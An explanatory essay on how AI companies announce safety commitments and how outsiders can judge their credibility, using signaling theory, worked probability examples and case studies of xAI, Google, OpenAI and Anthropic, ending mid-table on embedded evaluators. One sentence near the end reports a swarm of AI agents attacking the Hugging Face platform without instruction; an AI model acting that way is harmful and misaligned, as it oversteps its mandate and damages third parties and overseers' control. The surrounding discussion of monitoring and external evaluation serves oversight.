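# How AI companies announce safety commitments, and how to judge whether the commitments are credible

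## What makes a safety promise believable

A safety commitment is a company's statement that it will or will not do a specific thing to limit harm from its AI systems. For example, a company may promise to test whether each new model can help someone build a biological weapon, to let outside researchers examine the model before release, or to delay the release until certain safeguards work. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and their competitors make such promises in social media posts, interviews, policy documents on their websites, pledges signed with governments, legally required documents, and contracts. A commitment is credible to the extent that outsiders have good reason to expect the company to keep it.

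Outsiders depend on a company's statements about safety because the company holds most of the evidence. Its staff run the tests, keep the results and often use a new model before the public knows about it. Even people who grade the companies have to ask them for information. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a report card on the leading developers, includes a 34-question survey of the companies on whistleblowing, outside testing before release, internal use of models and general safety practice.

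A company may have legitimate reasons for withholding evidence. Brundage, a policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI, points out in *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment* that disclosing the information that would show an AI project to be harmless may compromise security, privacy or intellectual property. By his standard, outsiders would still need high confidence that a developer's statements about its tests and safeguards are complete and accurate, and that if the developer ever came to intend harm, they would see signs early enough to act.

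A company that keeps a promise can also lose sales or its lead. Two extra months of testing, for example, give a rival time in which it may sell the better product. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2025) observed that companies may see disclosing their models' hazardous capabilities as a risk to their reputation. Brundage expects developers to cut more corners when they cannot tell whether their rivals are taking precautions, so careful companies have their own reasons to want promises that others can believe.

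### The channels

A channel is the form and place in which a company makes a commitment. Kartik (2003), in *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk*, starts from the observation that people usually communicate through several channels, and that misreporting has a downside for the speaker in at least some of them. For AI companies, channels differ mainly in who can change the promise and what happens to a company that breaks it. The table gives the usual case for each channel.

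| Channel | Who speaks | Who can change it | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post, interview or essay | A company leader or employee | The speaker, at any time | Criticism and embarrassment |
| Safety framework: a published policy on which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it does on finding them | The company | The company, under its own rules | Criticism, protest by staff, legal risk if the text misled people |
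| System card: the report on a model's tests, risks and safeguards | The company | The company, by issuing a revision | Loss of trust, legal risk if the text misled people |
| Joint pledge: a voluntary commitment by several companies | The signatories, usually at a government's request | The signatories together, though any one of them can walk away | Public complaint, usually no legal penalty |
| Compliance framework: a document that a company publishes to meet a law | The company | The company, within the limits of the law | Investigation and possibly a fine |
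| Contract or settlement | The company and another party | Both parties together, sometimes only with a court's approval | A lawsuit, damages or loss of the deal |

The third column matters because when the speaker alone can cancel a promise, only the embarrassment of cancelling it holds the speaker to it. Schelling (1980), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, a study of bargaining first published in 1960, wrote that "the right to be sued is the power to make a promise". Textbooks list this right among the privileges of a corporation. Nobody wants to be sued, but a firm that nobody could sue would struggle to borrow money or sign a contract, since the other side would have no way to enforce the agreement.

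### What cheap talk can convey

A statement is cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by making it or going back on it. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* places cheap talk at one end of a continuum, where the listener cannot verify the statement and the speaker can lie without direct penalty. At the other end, the speaker can withhold information but cannot lie.

Cheap talk can convey information. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, modelled a sender who knows something and a receiver who acts on the sender's report. They found that the sender in effect reports only the range in which the truth lies, and that the report is more informative when the two sides' goals are more similar.

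A vague statement about risk can be credible when an exact figure would not be. Suppose a model's risk is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, only the company knows the true value, and the company wants the public to respond as if the risk were 10 points lower than it is. The public would disregard an exact figure because it would expect the company to understate it. But the company could credibly say "low" for a risk up to 70 and "high" for anything above. The public would then treat "low" as 35 and "high" as 85, the midpoints of the two ranges. A company with a true risk of 70 wants a response of 60, which is halfway between 35 and 85, so it has no preference between the words. Companies with lower risks prefer "low" and those with higher risks prefer "high", so companies use both words honestly, though "low" covers a wide range. If the company instead wanted the public to respond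 as if the risk were 25 points lower, it would say "low" whatever the true risk, and the word would convey nothing.

MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk* (2024), a set of lecture notes, explains that talk can reveal everything when the two sides have the same interests, and that it reveals nothing when their interests are directly opposed. AI developers fall somewhere between these extremes, depending on the subject. A developer wants to keep thieves away from its model about as much as the public does, so a plain statement that it takes theft seriously deserves some belief. Their interests are likely to be further apart on whether a model is ready for sale.

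### Why the cost has to differ

A costly signal is a statement or act that leaves the sender worse off, either immediately or if the sender later backs down. The classic treatment, *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973), is about employers who can observe an applicant's education but not their productivity. In its example, less productive applicants are worth 1 to the employer and more productive applicants are worth 2. A unit of education costs the less productive applicants 1 and the more productive applicants 0.5, counting effort as well as money. Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. Getting 1.5 units would cost a less productive applicant 1.5 to gain 1 in pay, so they don't get the education. It costs a more productive applicant only 0.75 to gain the same amount, so they do. The employer therefore pays each applicant what they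 are worth, even though education in this example makes nobody more productive.

The example works only because education costs the two groups different amounts. If it cost them the same, they would all make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing. So expense by itself is poor evidence of good intentions. A lavish safety conference costs a careless company no more than it costs a careful one. An outside audit is better evidence, because a careless company has more to fear from what the auditor will find.

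Spence's model of the job market differs from the AI industry in two ways. Employers in the model eventually learn how productive their recruits are and revise their beliefs, whereas outsiders may never learn whether an AI developer ran the tests it promised. Applicants in the model also look for work too rarely to build a reputation for honesty, while AI developers make promises year after year and so have a reputation to lose. Schelling called pledging one's reputation a potent means of commitment, and sometimes the only one, but added that it needs publicity, meaning that the audience must know both what was promised and what happened.

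### Four kinds of cost

Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two ways a state's leaders can make a signal credible. They tie their hands when they make a public commitment and will suffer at home if they do not follow through. They sink costs when they pay in advance, for instance by mobilizing troops. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, and on average they do better by tying their hands. He acknowledged that the logic that rules out bluffing in the model does not hold in every real case.

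Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, added two kinds of cost to the scheme, installment costs and reducible costs, by considering when the sender incurs a cost and whether that cost depends on the sender keeping its word. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University applied all four kinds to AI in its 2023 report *Decoding Intentions*. The report's case study of language models covers the GPT-4 system card and Anthropic's delayed release of its model Claude.

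A public commitment to test and evaluate models is an example of tying hands. It costs little to make, and the company suffers a loss only if it breaks it. Large investments in testing facilities are sunk costs, because the company can't get the money back whatever it does next. Installment costs are also unavoidable, but they fall due later. CSET's examples include accounting tools for the use of AI chips in data centers, which somebody has to keep running. Reducible costs are paid at the start, but the company can recover them through its later conduct. CSET cites investment in more interpretable models, whose workings people can follow. A company that goes on to offer such models might recover the money from customers who need to explain a system's decisions, but it will have wasted the investment if it loses interest.

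Real signals usually mix these kinds. Quek's example is a nuclear base on an ally's soil, where construction is a sunk cost and maintenance is an installment cost. He adds that a government that has only announced a base has not yet sunk any cost. Similarly, when a company announces a budget for safety research, outsiders have only a forecast of spending, which the company can still cut. Quek suggests that such a promise may need another penalty behind it, such as the embarrassment of breaking a public commitment.

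CSET wrote mainly for governments, and its *Summary of Decoding Intentions* cautions that commercial actors may think about costs differently. A fine that would embarrass a ministry may be an ordinary business expense for a company with large revenues.

### How far a signal should move an observer

Observers can compare signals using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. In an example with invented numbers, 200 companies might promise to test every model before release, and half of them would mean it. An observer who knows nothing else about a company should therefore start with a 50% probability that it would mean the promise.

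Now suppose that 90 of the 100 sincere companies post the promise on social media, and 80 of the 100 insincere ones do too, because posting is nearly free. The chance that a company that posts is sincere is then 90 out of 170, or about 53%. Suppose also that 60 of the sincere companies accept an outside audit of their testing, but only 10 of the insincere ones do. The chance that a company that accepts is sincere is then 60 out of 70, or about 86%.

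What counts is the ratio between the two rates. In odds form the rule is

odds after the signal = odds before × (rate among sincere companies ÷ rate among insincere companies).

The ratio is 1.125 for the post and 6 for the audit. A sceptic who starts at 20% would move to about 22% after the post and 60% after the audit.

Silence is also evidence. Of the 200 companies, 30 post nothing, and 10 of those are sincere, so the probability that a silent company is sincere falls to about 33%. When nearly every company makes a promise, making it is weak evidence of sincerity, but failing to make it counts against a company. Refusing the audit lowers the probability to about 31%, which is well short of proof of bad faith, since 40 of the 100 sincere companies also refused. They may have had trade secrets to protect, or they may have feared falling behind competitors. Rosenstock (2023) warns in *Beneficence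 Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* that expensive signals might be incompatible with competitive success.

Any such calculation is weak because nobody has measured the rates it uses. Rosenstock asks how hard each signal is to send without the conduct that should go with it. If companies could choose a friendly auditor and decide what the auditor sees, perhaps half of the insincere ones would accept an audit. Belief after an audit would then rise only to about 55%, barely higher than after a post, though the announcement would still use the word "audit".

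### When a promise holds under pressure

Sincerity on the day of the announcement does not settle the matter, because the temptation to break a promise may come much later. Schelling showed that a commitment with a limited penalty behind it works only if the penalty is larger than the gain from abandoning the commitment. He also noted that enforcement requires someone with the power to punish and a way to tell when punishment is due. Put together, these points give a condition for a promise to hold:

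chance that others detect the breach and act on it × loss that follows > gain from the breach.

Suppose a company could earn an extra $200 million by skipping promised tests and releasing a model early, but would lose $1 billion if it were caught and regulators or customers responded seriously. If outsiders have a 50% chance of noticing, and regulators or customers then have a 30% chance of responding, the combined chance is 15% and the expected loss is $150 million. The company therefore expects to profit from breaking its promise, even though the penalty is five times the gain. If the chance of a response rises to 50%, the expected loss is $250 million and the company does better by keeping its promise. These figures, which are also invented, describe a company that cares only about money. A company that values keeping its word for its own sake gains less from breaking it, so a smaller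 penalty is enough to deter it.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could assure other countries that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. It identifies two difficulties that also apply to companies. First, a penalty that looks large today may look trivial compared with what powerful AI could bring. If the gain from breaking the promise in the example grew to $5 billion, then at a 25% chance of detection and response, the loss would have to exceed $20 billion to deter the company. Second, intentions change, because people leave and those who stay change their minds. An observer may judge a chief executive's sincerity correctly and still be wrong about the company three years later.

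To make a threat credible, Schelling advised leaving as little room as possible for discretion in carrying it out. In one of his examples, from 1950, the agency that ran the Marshall Plan said it would give more aid to countries with sound policies and less to the others. It had not set baseline amounts, so nobody could have checked afterwards whether it had kept its word, and the plan was hard to believe. A promise of "more" safety testing with no stated baseline has the same problem.

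A company that does not yet know which tests will matter next year has an honest reason to avoid a rigid promise. Schelling recognized that commitments can trap the parties in positions from which neither can retreat, and Brundage allows that a decisive signal may require giving up more flexibility than a developer can accept. Outsiders can accept these reasons for keeping a promise flexible and still expect less from it.

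### Belief, good reason and value

Patell and Guest call a commitment credible when its audience believes that the sender will uphold it. This is perceived credibility. Here, "credibility" means warranted credibility, which depends on whether the audience has good grounds for that belief. A commitment can have either kind without the other. Quek's *Are Costly Signals More Credible?* (2016) reports experiments on sunk costs in which senders with strong resolve were more likely to pay for a signal, but receivers did not give way as the senders expected. In his later experiments, sunk, tied-hands and installment costs raised perceived credibility only when they were high, while reducible costs raised it even when they were low. *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes* (Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon, 2018) found more support for the theory, since both of Fearon's kinds of signal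 affected how members of Israel's parliament, and the public, judged a leader's resolve. All of this work concerns states in conflict, so it is only suggestive about companies, but it gives a reason not to judge an announcement's worth by whether people applaud it or are indifferent to it.

A promise's credibility is also separate from its value. A commitment to publish a system card with every major release is easy to keep and check, so an observer might give it a 95% chance of being kept. The same observer might give only a 30% chance to a commitment to stop developing a model that crosses a capability threshold, the level of dangerous ability at which a safety framework calls for stronger safeguards. The second commitment could still be worth far more to the public, because keeping it would prevent more harm. Ranking commitments by credibility alone would put the system card first and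 reward companies for promising only what requires little of them.

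## Working out what has been promised

Before asking whether a company will keep a promise, an outsider needs to know exactly what the company promised. Headlines are a poor guide, because they tend to leave out the conditions and dates on which a later dispute will turn. Six steps usually settle the matter:

1. Find the company's own words and the date on which it published them.
2. Identify who made the promise. A chief executive who gives a personal opinion in an interview has not necessarily spoken for the company.
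3. Identify the act. "Publish the test results" names one, and "take testing seriously" does not.
4. Look for conditions, including words such as "frontier", "deploy" or "as appropriate" that limit when the promise applies.
5. Find the deadline.
6. Write down what would count as a breach, preferably before looking at what the company did.

Often one of these questions can't be answered from the text. An outsider should then record it as unanswered rather than guess what the company meant, since the company may later interpret the text differently.

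The first step, reading the original commitment, is easy to skip, but secondhand accounts can get even simple facts wrong. In May 2024, Google and other companies signed safety pledges at an AI summit in Seoul. *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) gives the right month, but *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) and TIME both put the summit in February. Anyone who counted the months to a deadline from the wrong date could misjudge whether a company had met it.

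### What the verb allows

The main verb shows how much freedom the company has kept. The table applies six verbs to the same subject, starting with the weakest.

| Wording | What the company has given | What it can do later without going back on its words |
|---|---|---|
| "We believe outside testing is important" | An opinion | Release every model without outside testing |
| "We aim to have outsiders test our models" | A goal | Try and fail, or put other goals first |
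| "We plan to have outsiders test our models" | A present intention | Change the plan |
| "We expect outsiders to test our models" | A forecast | Turn out to be wrong |
| "We will have outsiders test our models" | A promise | Only what the stated conditions allow, unless it withdraws the promise first |
| "We commit to having outsiders test our models" | A promise that the company has labelled as one | The same, but it can hardly claim that nobody should have relied on it |

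This ranking is a rule of thumb, and neighbouring rows can swap places. For instance, "we expect" may be weaker than "we plan", because a company can forecast something without saying it will do anything to make it happen. "We may" is weaker than every phrase in the table.

A strong verb also commits a company to little if its object is vague. In its August 2025 safety framework, xAI (2025), the AI company founded by Elon Musk, described itself as "committed to continual improvement" and concluded that it might therefore change its approach to safety. In the June 2026 version, xAI (2026) wrote that it "will only proceed" with a model if the risks "are determined to be acceptable". Because xAI itself makes that determination, an outsider could establish a breach only by learning that the company had judged the risks unacceptable and gone ahead anyway.

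### xAI's missed deadline

In a draft of its framework dated 10 February 2025, the same company made a promise specific enough to check: "We plan to release an updated version of this policy within three months" (xAI, 2025). Under the six steps, this means that xAI was to publish an updated policy by 10 May, with no conditions, and that publishing nothing by then would be a breach. The promise set no standard for the update, so even a short revision would have been enough.

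A second file appeared ten days later. In it, xAI (2025) still called the text its first draft and repeated the sentence about three months, which, read literally, moved the deadline to 20 May. xAI can hardly have meant this file to be the promised update, since it promised the update again there.

xAI published no new policy by either date. *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now* (Çelebi, 2025) reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, noticed that the first deadline had passed. According to a TechCrunch article, *xAI’s promised safety report is MIA*, the company did not acknowledge the deadline on its official channels. In July, xAI released its Grok 4 model without a system card (Nolan, 2025, *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*). It published the updated framework on 20 August, 102 days after the first deadline and 92 days after the second.

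Strictly speaking, "we plan" left xAI free to change its mind. The company also had a respectable reason to want some freedom, since it wrote in the draft that such frameworks need to adapt as circumstances change. That would justify moving a deadline but not missing one without comment, because xAI had picked the date itself and could easily have announced a new one.

When xAI released Grok 4 without a system card, it departed from industry custom but not from its own draft. The draft covered only "future models not currently in development", which excluded any model xAI was already building in February, and outsiders could not tell whether Grok 4 was one of them. Even for the models the draft covered, xAI had written only that it "may publish" test results.

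In the February draft, xAI wrote that if it learned of an imminent and seriously harmful event, it "would immediately notify" law enforcement, would shut down a system that made a catastrophe materially more likely, and would review the event afterwards. In the August version, xAI also replaced "would" with "may" in all three places. This weakened the commitments less than it seems, because the draft had already introduced the whole list as steps the company would "potentially" take. The June 2026 version still uses "may" for the shutdown.

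The draft also contained example limits for six tests of dangerous knowledge or skill, such as a score of 15% on a virology test. xAI intended to set the real limits in a later version, but the August version set none of them. In AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs a site that tracks AI companies' safety practices, called the loss of these thresholds the biggest difference between the two texts. xAI did set two limits on behaviour. A model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and to lie in fewer than half the cases on a test of honesty under pressure. The company also wrote, "We plan to add additional thresholds tied to other benchmarks".

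In December, xAI (2025) repeated that sentence word for word alongside the same two limits. This plan has no deadline, so xAI cannot miss one. Its record on the plan that had a deadline gives outsiders little reason to count on the new thresholds.

### Disputes over scope words

Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model on 25 March 2025 without a model card, which is Google's name for a system card. It published the card 22 days later, on 16 April. As TIME reported, that version had only a brief section on safety tests, and details of specific evaluations followed on 28 April.

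Critics cited three earlier promises. At the White House in 2023, Google had agreed to publish reports on major public releases of models more powerful than existing ones. Later that year it accepted a G7 code under which developers "publicly report" what their systems can and cannot do. In Seoul it agreed to assess a model's risks before deploying it, and to explain whether and how outsiders such as governments take part in the assessment.

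Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, explained to TechCrunch that the model was an "experimental" release. She said the company had already run safety tests and would publish the card once it had collected feedback and was ready for a full launch. But by then Google had opened the model to all its free users. In August, 60 UK parliamentarians (now 63) signed PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), addressed to the head of Google DeepMind, which builds Gemini. They argued that a model anyone on the internet can use "has been deployed in every meaningful sense".

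The signatories' argument is more convincing. The "experimental" label could help Google only with promises that depend on deployment, and the White House promise was about public releases. Google has a stronger defence in that none of the passages its critics quoted sets a deadline for publishing a report. A company may therefore publish three weeks later than is customary in the industry without breaking the commitment it signed.

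Google had more trouble keeping its promise to explain the role of outsiders. When Nolan and Kahn asked in April whether British or American government testers had examined the model, the company did not answer. The revised card of 28 April mentioned external testers without naming them. Google did not tell TIME until August that it had shared the model with the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, and with outside experts, including the firm Apollo Research. Google said the institute had received the model only after its release, so the institute's findings cannot have informed the decision to release it.

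In *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to the development of more powerful AI, accused Google of violating the spirit of its promise to assess risks before deployment and explicitly violating its promise to explain the role of governments. Google maintained that it was fulfilling all its public commitments. Google could add that it did eventually explain that role, but answering a magazine five months after the release is a poor way to honour a promise of transparency.

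The parliamentarians asked Google to define deployment as the point when the public can use a model, to publish a timeline for its safety reports, and to say who tested each model and on what dates. There would have been much less to argue about if the original pledge had included the definition and the timeline.

OpenAI's dispute was over the word "frontier", which usually refers to the most capable models at the time. On 14 April 2025 the company released GPT-4.1 to software developers without a system card. A spokesperson said in TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025) that none would follow because GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model". According to Nolan, the company reasoned that its own o3 and o4-mini models did better on many tests. When OpenAI added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT in May, it also said that the model introduced no new kinds of input, output or interaction,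 as TechCrunch reported in *OpenAI brings its GPT-4.1 models to ChatGPT*.

This is a reasonable reading of the White House promise, which covered only models that went beyond the existing ones. Researchers replied that OpenAI was lowering its standards of transparency. Their complaint was about custom, since developers had normally published a safety report with each major model. They could also point out that a fault in a widely used model can do harm even if a better model exists, and that OpenAI gave the smaller GPT-4.1 mini to ChatGPT's free users.

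OpenAI seems to have moved toward its critics since then. In May 2025 it opened a web page on how it tests its models. Goldman (2025), in *When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know*, saw this as an attempt to be more transparent. That November OpenAI published the *GPT‑5.1 Instant and GPT‑5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) for an update whose safeguards it described as largely unchanged, and in July 2026 the *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) for a pair of voice models. But OpenAI could stop publishing these documents without breaking a promise. The wording of a commitment was at issue again in 2026, when critics and OpenAI disagreed about what its safety framework required for GPT-5.3-Codex.

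### How wording disappears

All of this assumes that the original text is still available. A company can edit a page at the same address, delete a passage, or replace a document with a newer version. Many such changes are harmless or even welcome. Google's revision of the Gemini card on 28 April added information, but a visitor in May could no longer see how little the company had published at first.

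A change is silent when the company does not tell readers about it. Google's AI Principles, the published rules for its work on AI, included a pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance until the company removed it in February 2025. Google published a blog post about the new principles, but Senator Markey's office (2025) complained in a letter to the company that the post did not mention the removal and came closest with a general line about pursuing AI "responsibly". Someone who read only the post and the new principles would not have known that the pledge had been removed.

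xAI's draft contains a smaller example. The company had first written that its Grok models could answer dangerous requests from vetted users such as safety auditors. In the file of 20 February it added a second exemption, for information that is already easy to find, including through an internet search. The exemption may be sensible, but xAI did not mark the change. When METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, listed companies' frameworks that March, it linked to the second file, so a reader who followed the link would not have seen the original.

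Archives are the main remedy. The Wayback Machine, a free service of the Internet Archive, stores copies of web pages and records the date and time of each capture. PauseAI used copies of the Gemini card from 17 April and 2 May to show that Google had added the mention of external testers between those dates. Two copies show only that a page changed at some point between them, and the archive may have no copy from the days that matter, so it helps to save a page on the day of the announcement.

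Some tools automatically compare versions of a web page. One of them, ConductAtlas (2026), stored versions of an OpenAI page from 4 and 6 July 2026. It calculated a hash for each, a string of characters that changes if the text does, and then compared the versions sentence by sentence. It found trivial changes in two of eight sentences, the removal of a title and the addition of the word "Loading". The page only introduces OpenAI's governance framework and links to it, so someone who monitored only that page could miss an edit to the framework itself.

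Companies can make this detective work unnecessary by recording their revisions. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025) has a version number on its pages and a change log at the back. A company could leave a change out of its log, but that would be harder to excuse than an unannounced edit to a document with no log.

### Keeping plans apart from commitments

A company that gets the same blame for changing a plan as for breaking a promise may stop publishing its plans. In a post for AI Lab Watch, Stein-Perlman advises companies to take good safety measures, announce them and, where relevant, show that they are taking them. He argues that an announcement makes the company more likely to follow through and may lead other companies to do the same. He also thinks companies should sometimes explain what they plan to do in various situations, but distinguish these plans from binding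 commitments. Anthropic now does something similar by calling some aims in its safety policy "public goals".

The risk is that companies will call everything a plan. Stein-Perlman suggests dealing with uncertainty by attaching conditions to commitments. People disagree about how dangerous AI is, but a company can still commit now to how it will respond if particular warning signs appear. Instead of writing "we aim to strengthen our safeguards as risks grow", it could write "if a model passes this test, we will not release it until outside testers have failed to break its safeguards". The second sentence does not restrict the company if the danger never arrives, and an outsider can say what would breach it.

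He proposes a similar device for measures that would be costly and ineffective for one company to take alone. The company commits to act if it receives assurance that all the other leading developers will act too, and it explains how they could provide that assurance. Without the explanation, the company could always say that the assurance it received was not good enough.

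## Posts, interviews and essays by company leaders

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, promised in an essay on his own website to let outside evaluators work inside the company. The same day Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote on X that OpenAI would do the same. Each company would probably have needed weeks to draft the same promise for a safety framework or a contract.

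Such statements also reach a large audience, including investors. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body for AI in an essay that July, and by September Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing how to create one, according to Rubio-Licht's *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (2026). When Amodei published a sequel on 30 November, shares in Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell. Mynavi News linked the fall to his remark that Anthropic was replacing outside software with its own (*Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱*, 2026).

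A leader who personally makes a promise stakes their reputation on it. Readers will attribute a post on Sam Altman's account to him, but they may not know whom to blame when a company changes a policy document.

A chief executive can make a commitment in a post, interview or essay without asking the board, the lawyers or the staff who would have to do the work. The terms are often vague, no rule governs how the speaker may change them, and usually nobody is assigned to carry them out. An outsider should therefore ask whether the speaker could bind the company, whether the company has repeated the promise in a formal document, and whether anyone received a budget or a deadline to fulfill it.

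A chief executive can normally bind the company, at least until the board objects or appoints a successor, but a researcher giving an interview cannot. A leader's statement is more credible if the company repeats it in a formal document, where it has more to lose by being wrong. For example, Anthropic disclosed in a share prospectus filed on 26 October 2026 that it had put off training a new model for more than a month, and Amodei told the public about the delay in his November essay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* is scathing about the delay but accepts that something changed, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

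### OpenAI's 20% of compute

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI announced a team to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, would lead the team. OpenAI promised to dedicate 20% of the compute it had "secured to date" to this problem over four years. Compute is processing time on the specialised chips that run AI models, and the team needed it to run large experiments.

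This was good for an informal announcement. OpenAI made it on its own website, named the people in charge, and gave them a compute budget and a deadline. But it did not publish how much compute it had secured or how much the team would get each year.

The words "secured to date" also made the promise smaller than it sounded. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of compute by July 2023 (an invented figure). It had then promised the work 20 units, or 5 a year if spread evenly over four years. If the company was using 200 units a year by 2025, those 5 units would be 2.5% of that year's compute. Someone who remembered the promise as "a fifth of OpenAI's compute" would have expected 40 units that year, eight times as much.

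Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024. Leike wrote on X that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had become a lower priority than products. OpenAI broke up the team and moved its work to other research groups. Later that month, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous kind of AI* (Kahn, 2024) cited people familiar with the team who said it never received close to the promised 20% and that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down its requests for chips.

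The refused requests, and especially the decision to disband the team, are hard to reconcile with a plan to provide most of the compute later. OpenAI could have had such a plan, since it still had three years left and larger experiments might have been more useful towards the end. The evidence for the refusals comes largely from unnamed sources, but Leike made his complaint under his own name and was in a position to know.

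In July 2023 OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to research on controlling superintelligent AI. A year later five US senators asked Altman whether OpenAI would honour the promise. He answered on X on 1 August 2024 that OpenAI was committed, as it had said the previous July, to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to safety efforts "across the entire company". This differed from the original promise in two ways. Safety efforts across a company can include the filters and product tests that it needs anyway to sell its models. Altman's version also promised more compute, since a fifth of all OpenAI's compute would be far more than a fifth of what it had secured by mid-2023. He gave no figures for either version, so outsiders could not check either.

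The announced budget did not protect the team, because the team's leaders had no way to insist on it except by resigning. OpenAI could have made the promise much firmer by stating an amount of compute and reporting each year how much the team had used.

### Did Anthropic promise not to advance the frontier?

OpenAI put its promise in writing, but Anthropic's critics and defenders disagree about whether Anthropic made one at all. Many people who worry about AI risk believed the company had promised not to advance the frontier, meaning it would not release a model more capable than its competitors' best. In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, which it said was more capable than any model its competitors had released.

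The evidence for a promise comes mostly from private conversations. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic, believed that the company had an explicit policy of this kind. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, recalled that a long talk with Amodei in October 2022 left him thinking Anthropic would build frontier models for its safety research but release only second-best ones, and would wait for someone else to raise the standard. One critic of the company says that Nishad Singh, a former executive of FTX, which also invested early in Anthropic, had the same impression. Others say they heard it from Anthropic employees.

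In *Core Views on AI Safety*, published in March 2023, Anthropic said it generally did not publish its research on making models more capable because "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". It also said it had held back the first version of Claude in 2022 and begun to release it once the gap between the model and the public state of the art had narrowed. The first statement gives a reason for not publishing research and the second describes past conduct, but neither covers what Anthropic will release in future.

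*Artificial Guarantees*, a list of inconsistent statements and broken promises compiled by the campaign group ControlAI, words Anthropic's position more strongly than the company did. It gives the position as "will not work to advance state-of-the-art capabilities", which is a promise, whereas Anthropic's own phrase, "do not wish", expressed only a preference. The list contrasts the stronger version with the company's boast that Claude 3.5 Sonnet "raises the industry bar for intelligence".

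Some Anthropic employees replied that holding back had never been an explicit commitment, only the company's working priority at the time. Outside defenders added that people who worry about AI risk tend to hear a statement of current intentions as a promise, and that these people had based a firm expectation on a few impressions and one offhand remark. The critics' best answer is that Moskovitz and Branwen are very different people, unlikely to have made the same mistake independently. The mistake also benefited Anthropic, which was looking for investors and recruits among people who cared about this point.

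The public record contains no commitment by Anthropic to hold back its best models, so nobody can show that it broke one. But Amodei probably described an intention in terms that his listeners reasonably took for a policy. They bore the risk of that misunderstanding, because an investor who relies on a conversation has no text to point to later. Anthropic could have corrected the misunderstanding while it was still benefiting from it. It could also have stated in writing that holding back its best models was its current policy and that it would announce any change. Investors and recruits would then have known what to expect, and Anthropic would have remained free to compete.

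Amodei (2026) has since argued, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, that a company can do more to move its rivals toward responsible practices if it is ahead of them, which is hard to reconcile with a policy of staying second. He concedes that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

### The embedded-evaluator pledges

The September 2026 pledges were public from the start, and by December outsiders could compare them with signed agreements. An embedded evaluator is an external evaluator who works inside a company for a period of time. Until recently, external evaluators usually tested a finished model shortly before its release.

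Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives reasons why that is too late. A company may use a dangerous model internally long before releasing it. Much of the risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model, and testing the model alone cannot reveal those. Both points had become pressing that July, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, attacked the AI platform Hugging Face without being told to.

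In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called on every leading developer to give a team of evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The team would verify that the company followed its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess how it trained its models. He compared the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. "Anthropic is unilaterally committing to this step now", he wrote. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes his view that such evaluators can check a company's claims about its practices "at the level of nuts and bolts". If he is right, keeping this promise would make many of Anthropic's other promises easier to check.

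Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Altman called evaluators with employee-like access a good idea and said OpenAI would adopt them. Altman and Anthropic's CEO both had the authority to commit their companies, and "now" is about as early as a deadline can be. The weak point was the term "employee-like", because some employees can read nearly everything and talk to anyone, while others see only what their own project needs.

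According to Constantin's *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026), OpenAI published four areas and seven principles for outside assessments on 22 September, including time for the company to fix problems before assessors publish them. Eight days later, Apollo Research warned in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that the evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if their findings had little influence on decisions. In October, Reuters reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared exposing trade secrets. NDTV added in *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* that Anthropic later became more open in the talks.

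On 15 October, 33 days after Amodei's essay, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started to give employee-like access to a team from METR, the nonprofit Amodei had named as an example. On 16 November, 65 days after Altman's post, OpenAI named four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table shows the main arrangements.

| Evaluator | Work | Main limits |
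|---|---|---|
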